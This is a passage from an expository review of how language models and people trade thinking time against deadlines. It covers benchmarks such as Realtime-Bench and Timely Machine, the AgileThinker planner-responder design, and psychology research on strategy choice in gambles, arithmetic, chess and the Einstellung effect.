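Thinking may be linked to value partly because the model thinks longer about samples where rejecting would be a mistake. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, late answers were again worth more, but this time thinking delivered slightly more value than fast mode, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for the size of the error than for which mode was best at 2.1 seconds.

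Barazandeh and colleagues also compared several models on 480 decisions, most chosen to be harder than usual. As with A, B and C, the best choice changed with the deadline. At 2.1 seconds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in fast mode scored highest, with 0.284 out of a possible 0.476. Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking had scored only 0.047 by then, but reached 0.454 once all its answers had arrived. From 4 seconds on, a faster and more expensive version of Opus was best.

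One remedy is to run both modes at once, using the thinking answer if it arrives in time and the fast one otherwise. In a calculation from recorded answers, this earned 0.0077 points more per decision than the better single mode, averaged over five deadlines, at 1.78 times the cost of thinking alone. In a live test, the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

A busy server makes deadlines harder to meet. On one graphics processor running the small model Qwen3-8B, raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 tripled the total output per second. But each thinking answer was generated at about half the speed, and the share of these answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79% to 1.4%. All the fast answers still met the deadline.

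### More reasoning with the clock running

In games and on websites, the situation also changes while the model thinks. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, built 20 game tasks and 30 web tasks of this kind, such as steering a snake towards apples or winning a live auction. They ran them with three kinds of clock:

- With a real clock, the task continues for as long as the model takes to answer.
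- With a paused clock, it stops while the model thinks.
- With a token clock, it advances by one second for every 64 tokens the model writes, which removes differences in server speed.

They gave six models low and high settings for reasoning effort. When the clock was paused, more effort improved the success rate of all six. When time passed during reasoning, the effect depended on the model:

| Model | Clock | Tasks completed, low effort | Tasks completed, high effort |
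|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paused | 42% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Real | 16% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Paused | 62% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Token | 44% | 30% |
| Kimi-K3 | Token | 24% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Real | 6% | 8% |

With only 50 tasks, the two-point gain for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live amounts to one task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 lost more than two points, so a setting that helps without a time limit can hurt performance under a deadline.

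Speed alone wasn't enough either. One model designed for quick decisions usually responded in under a second, but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra at high effort, the most reliable of the 12 models tested with a real clock, did so on 36%. People scored 72% on the games, and the best model scored 32%. People also acted faster, every 0.87 seconds on average compared with 2.9 seconds or more for the models. On the web tasks, which had long instructions and unfamiliar rules, GPT-6 Astra completed 52% and people 7%.

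### Whether models can judge elapsed time

An automatic judge sorted the 2,326 failed attempts in Realtime-Bench by cause. In 19% of them, the main fault was that the model hadn't adjusted the length of its reasoning to the time available. In a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned the limit in its reasoning but then kept rechecking coordinates, and its first move took 12.5 seconds.

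Haiku's fast mode made a different mistake in an earlier laboratory test, in which the model could also request more measurements. The prompt gave the cutoff and the duration of every step, but the model had to work out that no further step would fit. Requests to continue when it should have accepted the sample caused about 70% of fast mode's losses. Thinking removed most of these requests, so some reasoning about time can be worth the time it takes.

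In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adapt to a time budget. They measured how long each model normally took on a problem, then gave it a fraction or a multiple of that time. The model could call a timer that reported the seconds elapsed, and a late answer counted as wrong. The table gives the results for three quarters of the normal time.

| Model | Competition maths (AIME): on time / right / used timer | Science questions (GPQA): on time / right / used timer | Easier maths (MATH): on time / right / used timer |
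|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% / 33% / 100% | 43% / 33% / 100% | 75% / 74% / 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% / 30% / 40% | 48% / 44% / 8% | 34% / 34% / 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% / 27% / 53% | 36% / 20% / 94% | 48% / 42% / 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% / 27% / 27% | 34% / 28% / 52% | 46% / 42% / 26% |
| TimelyLM-8B | 53% / 33% / 100% | 52% / 36% / 100% | 56% / 52% / 100% |

Access to a clock was not enough to make models meet their deadlines. DeepSeek-V3.2 used the timer on every problem and still missed two thirds of the AIME deadlines. The Qwen models wrote answers of almost the same length whether they had three quarters of their normal time or three times as much.

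Ma and colleagues made TimelyLM-8B by training Qwen3-8B further, first on a larger model's solutions under various time limits. They then trained it with a reward that was zero for late answers and included a bonus for correct answers, which grew with the share of the time budget used. The trained model met more deadlines and reasoned for longer when it had more time. On one simple geometry problem with a limit of 5.31 seconds, it checked the timer after 0.54 seconds, solved the problem, checked again at 1.36 seconds and stopped.

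On-time answers weren't always right. On AIME, the share of answers that arrived on time rose from 30% to 53%, but the share of right answers rose only from 27% to 33%, probably two more problems out of 30. On the easier maths problems, most on-time answers were also right.

Ma and colleagues also used text adventure games to test which model size makes the best use of a fixed time budget. When the game responded instantly, Qwen3-8B beat the larger 14B and 32B models on one game with budgets of 50 to 120 seconds, because it could try more actions. When the game took about 50 seconds to respond to each action, all the models had time for about the same number of actions, and the 32B model was best in all four games. The smallest models did badly regardless of the delay.

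The value of extra time also depended on the task. More time clearly raised scores in the games but hardly helped when the models wrote machine learning programs, where the first few attempts mostly determined the result.

### A fast responder beside a slow planner

A system that can't predict how long to think can run quick and slow reasoning at the same time. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested this on three games: crossing a road with moving cars, steering a snake, and cooking with a partner. Each game moves on after a set number of tokens, and if the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

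AgileThinker has two parts, a planner and a responder. The planner, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, works without interruption on a position that may already be out of date. Towards the end of each step, the responder, the quicker model DeepSeek-V3, chooses a move using the current position and whatever the planner has written so far, so a plan can be useful before it is complete. Unlike SOFAI's slow solver, the planner runs at the same time as the responder.

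Each part has a weakness on its own, which Wen and colleagues measured by varying difficulty and time pressure separately. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the three games.

| Change | Responder alone | Planner alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| From easy to hard games, 8,000 tokens per step | 0.89 to 0.15 | – | 0.88 to 0.50 |
| From 32,000 to 4,000 tokens per step, medium games | Steady | 0.92 to 0.05 | 0.90 to 0.58 |

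In one snake game, the responder went for the nearest food and crashed three moves later. The planner on its own had detected this trap, but it was still processing the position from two moves earlier. When the responder could use the planner's partial reasoning, it turned towards safer food.

The advantage remained when Wen and colleagues measured time in minutes instead of tokens:

| Game | Responder alone | Planner alone | AgileThinker |
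|---|---|---|---|
| Road crossing | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Each step in this test lasted six minutes, far longer than a driver or a robot would have, and all the models came from DeepSeek. AgileThinker also uses more computation than either part alone, because both models run at the end of every step.

Using only the reasoning model and cutting it off when the step ends is a simpler design, but it scored 0.01, against 0.39 for the quicker model. A reasoning model stopped halfway usually hasn't chosen a move, so it behaves like a contract algorithm run without a time limit set in advance.

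AgileThinker still requires a choice of how much of each step the responder gets. With 500 tokens, the responder had too few to use the planner's advice. With too large a budget, it finished early and left the planner's latest reasoning unused. The best budget was about 5,000 tokens in the road game and 2,000 in the other two, close to the most that the responder writes when it has no limit. AgileThinker did better than either model alone across a wide range of budgets.

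## How people order and switch strategies under time pressure

People scored more than twice as high as the best language model on the fast games in Realtime-Bench, so they must have some way of adjusting their thinking to the time available. Psychologists have mostly studied this adjustment with slower tasks, in which they can record what a person looks at before deciding.

### Four ways to choose a gamble

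Payne, Bettman and Johnson studied choices like the one below in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986; journal version 1988). A person picks one of four gambles, and chance then determines which column applies. The last column gives each gamble's average payoff.

| Gamble | 20% chance | 4% chance | 7% chance | 69% chance | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.86 | $1.18 | $4.96 | $0.84 | $2.35 |
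| 2 | $1.38 | $3.34 | $8.49 | $2.91 | $3.01 |
| 3 | $8.04 | $1.07 | $0.54 | $6.85 | $6.42 |
| 4 | $1.00 | $0.72 | $0.71 | $8.47 | $6.12 |

Payne and colleagues compared ten rules for such choices, including these four:

- Weighted sum: multiply each payoff by its probability, add up the results for each gamble and take the highest total. This picks gamble 3.
- Equal weights: ignore the probabilities and add up the payoffs. This also picks gamble 3, by a narrow margin.
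- Lexicographic: look only at the most likely outcome and take the highest payoff there. This picks gamble 4.
- Elimination by aspects: start with the most likely outcome, drop every gamble whose payoff is below a cutoff, and continue with the next most likely outcome. With a cutoff of $5, gambles 3 and 4 survive the first round and only gamble 3 survives the second.

Accuracy is measured on a scale where 0 is the result of picking at random and 1 is the best possible choice. A random pick here is worth $4.47 on average, so gamble 4 scores 0.85. Someone who starts with the weighted-sum strategy but runs out of time after two gambles has to take gamble 2, which is worth less than a random pick.

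Payne and colleagues then simulated the rules on random problems with two to eight options and two to eight outcomes. They counted each elementary operation, such as reading a number or adding two numbers, as one step, and stopped each rule after a fixed number of steps.

| Rule | Average steps without a limit | Accuracy with similar probabilities (150 steps / 50 steps) | Accuracy with very unequal probabilities (150 steps / 50 steps) |
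|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 160 | 0.91 / 0.28 | 0.91 / 0.28 |
| Equal weights | 85 | 0.88 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.55 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.70 / 0.47 | 0.90 / 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 87 | 0.70 / 0.49 | 0.76 / 0.65 |

The weighted sum does best with plenty of time. It does worst with very little because it finishes one option before starting the next. With 50 steps, a rough look at every option is better than a careful look at some. The best rough rule depends on the probabilities and the options. When Payne and colleagues removed every option that another one beat on all outcomes, the accuracy of the equal-weights rule without a time limit fell from 0.89 to 0.41 for similar probabilities.

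### What people did with 15 or 25 seconds

To find out whether people adapt in the same way, Payne and colleagues hid the numbers behind boxes on a screen. Each box opened only while the mouse was inside it, so the program could record which numbers people looked at, in what order and for how long. Sixteen students each made 40 choices among gambles, 20 of them with a 15-second limit. People in a pilot study had taken about 50 seconds per choice without a limit. At the end, each student played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Another ten students did the same with a 25-second limit.

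| Measure | First group, no limit | First group, 15 seconds | Second group, no limit | Second group, 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of viewing time on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Search pattern | −0.22 | −0.28 | about 0 | about 0 |

The search pattern score runs from 1, when people always move to another number for the same gamble, to −1, when they always compare different gambles on the same outcome. The weighted sum requires searching within each gamble, while the lexicographic rule and elimination by aspects require comparing gambles on one outcome at a time.

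With 25 seconds, the students mostly used the same approach but worked faster. There was weak evidence that they also concentrated on the most likely outcome, and none that they changed their search pattern. With 15 seconds, they sped up further, concentrated more clearly on the important numbers and compared gambles by outcome slightly more often. Payne and colleagues suggest that as time budgets shrink, people first speed up, then narrow their search, then change strategy.

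The evidence for the last step is weak. The deadline changed the search pattern by only 0.06, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two groups differed by about 0.2 even without a time limit. The order also comes from comparing two small groups of students, because no student worked under both deadlines.

On average, practice affected accuracy as much as the deadline did. In the first half of the experiment, the 15-second limit cut accuracy from 0.63 to 0.33. In the second half, accuracy was 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it, so the students had apparently learned to choose well within 15 seconds. However, Payne and colleagues judged the choices by average payoff, and someone who dislikes risk may have good reasons to choose differently.

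A simpler search under a tight deadline doesn't prove that people pick strategies well, because they may have no choice but to simplify. Better evidence comes from the same experiment, where the search pattern moved from −0.12 to −0.37 when one outcome was much more likely than the others. This was about four times the effect of the deadline. Saving effort can't explain the change, because the rules take the same number of steps whether the probabilities are similar or not. The students seem to have noticed which rule would be accurate.

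Later experiments found broadly similar results. Pachur (2022) cites two, from 2008 and 2016, in which people under time pressure relied more on strategies that don't let strengths on minor attributes make up for a weakness on the main one. *When time is money* describes two experiments in which there was no fixed deadline but delay was costly. People generally adapted to this, but they failed when features of the task conflicted. When delay was costly, those told to aim for accuracy earned less on average than those told to save effort, possibly because they kept thinking after the extra accuracy was no longer worth the time.

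### How children choose between ways of adding

Payne and colleagues' students improved within an hour. The psychologist Robert Siegler studied the same kind of learning in children over weeks and years. A young child adding 3 and 5 may recall the answer, count up from 5, count everything from 1, or guess. Siegler found that the same child uses several of these methods, sometimes on the same problem on different days. In a 1986 paper that Payne and colleagues quote, he argued that using several strategies makes sense because they differ in accuracy, speed, mental effort and the problems they suit.

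Siegler and Jeff Shrager's 1984 model resembles a cascade. In it, a child's memory links each problem to several possible answers, some more strongly than others. The child recalls one answer and says it if its link is stronger than a confidence threshold. If not, the child tries again, up to a limit, and then falls back on a slower method such as counting. Each answer the child gives strengthens its link to the problem, so recall gradually replaces counting on easy sums. This includes wrong answers, so hard sums, where counting often goes wrong, take longer to learn.

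Siegler's later models also keep a record of how fast and accurate each strategy has been, both overall and on particular kinds of problem. The child usually picks a strategy with a good record but sometimes tries another.

Children can be slow to switch even when they know a better method. In 1989, Siegler and Eric Jenkins followed four- and five-year-olds who could add by counting from 1 but didn't yet count up from the larger number. Most discovered the shortcut during the weeks of practice, but used it only now and then. They used it much more after the researchers gave them sums such as 2 + 21, where counting up takes two steps and counting from 1 takes at least 23. On small sums, the shortcut saves so little that children have hardly any reason to prefer it.

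### Lieder and Griffiths' model

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2017) treat the choice of strategy as a problem in rational metareasoning, the theory behind the value of computation. Their model has the following steps:

1. It notes some features of the problem, such as how long a list is.
2. For each strategy, it uses those features to predict the reward and the time needed, based on past experience.
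3. It subtracts the cost of the time from the reward. The cost of a minute is what the person could otherwise earn in it.
4. It runs the strategy with the highest result, then uses the outcome to correct its predictions.

The predictions in the second step are uncertain, so the model draws each one at random from the plausible values. It will sometimes draw a high value for a strategy it has rarely tried, and so choose that strategy.

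Strategies A, B and C from the earlier example show how the third step works. They take 1, 5 and 30 minutes and succeed 30%, 60% and 95% of the time. The table gives the expected reward minus the time, in minutes.

| Value of a solution (minutes) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | −20.5 |
| 40 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| 100 | 29 | 55 | 65 |

A person who follows the model would pick A if a solution is worth 10 minutes, B if it is worth 40 and C if it is worth 100. The model considers only one strategy at a time. Weitzman's rule also accounts for the strategies still available after a failure. If the person could try several, the rule would have them start with A in all three cases.

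To test the model against rival theories, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues taught people two ways of sorting a list, one efficient for long, jumbled lists and the other for lists already nearly in order. After some practice, people tended to choose the method that suited the list. Earlier theories of strategy learning didn't predict these choices, partly because some assume people learn only which strategy has worked best overall. In the 2017 paper, the model also reproduced older findings on gambles and children's arithmetic.

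The model still needs someone to specify which features people notice. If it lacks the feature that matters, such as how jumbled a list is, it can't learn when to switch strategies, and neither can a person who overlooks that feature.

### Thinking time in online chess

Chess players have limited time and aren't told how much to spend on each move. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, examined more than 12 million online games to see whether players think longer when thinking helps more. They had Stockfish choose a move after searching one move deep and again after searching 15 moves deep. They estimated the benefit of thought as how much the second choice improves the player's chance of winning over the first, which is zero if the two choices are the same.

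Chess players spent more time on positions where thinking had a larger benefit, and stronger players adjusted their time more. The relationship became stronger when Russek and colleagues counted only the information a player had at the moment of choosing. They also measured how much using time lowers a player's chance of winning, since a chess player wants to win before the clock runs out. Many theories, including Lieder and Griffiths's, instead value a minute at a person's average earnings per minute. A simple model based on the lower chance of winning reproduced the broad shape of the players' behaviour.

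Russek and colleagues don't claim that players consciously weigh whether more thought is worth the time, since a habit or rule of thumb could produce the same pattern. The pattern shows only that players adjust their thinking time in the right direction, and they could still think for too long or too briefly on most moves. Stockfish is also an imperfect stand-in for a human player, since it predicts people's moves only 35% to 40% of the time.

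Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, looked at just two recurring positions, each with more than 12,000 recorded moves. Shallow and deep searches pick the same move in one position, but in the other the deep search finds a move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. The games ranged from one minute per player to 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move.

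In slower games, players took longer over both positions, but the increase was much larger in the position where thought could help. Their moves improved only in that position, and the improvement levelled off after the shortest time limits. Weaker players gained most from extra time, while stronger ones already played good moves in the fastest games. This is compatible with the larger study, since stronger players may be better at telling which positions need thought and still need less time in a given position. Because there were only two positions, other differences between them could explain part of the result.

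Chess players also choose when to stop thinking, which makes it hard to judge how much extra thought helps. The news site Silicon Canals reports on a study in which players with a larger time budget made better moves, yet within a game the moves they spent longest on tended to be worse. A player can check an obvious good move quickly, but one who finds three plausible moves keeps thinking and may still choose wrongly. The difficulty of the position then explains both the long thought and the mistake, so comparing fast and slow moves without accounting for difficulty would make thinking look harmful.

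Extra time doesn't always help, even when an experimenter sets the time limit. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. In one experiment, as Kuperwajs and colleagues describe it, people planned further ahead when they had more time per move but didn't play better, possibly because they also overlooked more.

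### Does intuition run first?

In all these studies, people switch between fast and slow thinking. Psychologists disagree about whether slow thinking starts after fast thinking or at the same time. In the serial view, held by Jonathan Evans, Keith Stanovich and Daniel Kahneman among others, intuition supplies an answer and deliberation sometimes corrects it, as in SOFAI. In the parallel view, associated with Seymour Epstein and Steven Sloman, both start together and compete, as in AgileThinker.

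Both views have a problem. If deliberation always starts immediately, people waste effort on every easy question. If it starts only when needed, some other process must detect the need first.

An experiment with a deadline provides evidence for the serial view. Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes (2005) asked people whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. For example, "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow. People who had to answer within ten seconds relied more on how believable the conclusion was, and less on logic, than people with no time limit. We would expect this if belief comes first and logic needs time.

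In 2011, Simon Handley, Stephen Newstead and Dries Trippas reversed the task by asking some people to judge whether a conclusion was believable and to ignore the logic. If people process logic only after belief, it shouldn't affect these judgements. But logic interfered with judgements of belief more than belief interfered with judgements of logic, and in some of the experiments the judgements of belief also took longer. This fits the parallel view better, although most of the arguments were simple, and people may grasp their logic almost at once.

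In other experiments, people answer the same question twice. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2017) had people give a first answer under a tight deadline while holding a pattern of dots in memory, which left little capacity for deliberation. They could then think for as long as they liked and answer again. People who ended up with the right answer had usually given it the first time, so deliberation corrects intuition less often than the serial view suggests. But the result doesn't show that deliberation starts at once, because a quick right answer may itself be an intuition.

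This possibility led to hybrid accounts, such as those of De Neys and of Gordon Pennycook and colleagues. A question can trigger several intuitions of different strength, including correct ones learned through practice. If one is much stronger than the rest, the person gives that answer. If two are about equally strong, the person notices the conflict without deliberating and then starts to deliberate, much as Soar opens a substate after a tie.

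Two findings support this account. People who say that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents are less confident than when they answer a similar question without the trap, so they seem to sense that something is wrong. And in experiments that Esther Boissin, De Neys and colleagues published in 2021, a short explanation of the problem led many people to solve new versions correctly under time pressure. Answers that had needed deliberation became intuitive, much as chunking replaces a search with a rule. But the hybrid accounts are harder to refute than the older views, because they can explain fast answers, right or wrong, by the strength of an intuition that nobody can measure directly.

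### When people fail to switch

A strong intuition can also prevent people from trying anything else. In 1942, Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water with three jars. In one problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100. The solution was to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. The same method solved several more problems.

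The next problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The long method works, but 23 − 3 is much simpler. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while people without the practice almost always found the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the long method gives 42 and only 28 − 3 works. Many of the practised group failed to solve this problem.

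Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for attitude or setting. Liu and Wang attribute it to relying too much on familiar strategies, which people recall most easily and prefer when time is short. Repeating the long method in the second problem is partly reasonable, since it is certain to work and saves the effort of searching. Using it in the third problem is a clearer failure, because the arithmetic shows at once that it doesn't work.

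Expertise doesn't remove the effect. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008) showed strong chess players a position with a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three, and asked for the fastest win. Many found the familiar checkmate and missed the shorter one. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked, players of the same strength found the shorter one. With the familiar solution present, the players performed like people about three standard deviations weaker. The best players were the least affected.

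The chess players said they had kept searching for a faster win, but their eye movements showed that they were still looking at the squares that mattered for the checkmate they had already found. More time would therefore have helped them less than they thought, because they were spending it on the old strategy.

Payne and colleagues' students may have switched strategies more easily than Luchins's participants because their task gave them frequent cues to switch. Problems with similar and unequal probabilities came in random order, and a clock on the screen showed when time was short. Luchins's participants met one kind of problem several times in a row and had no signal when it changed.
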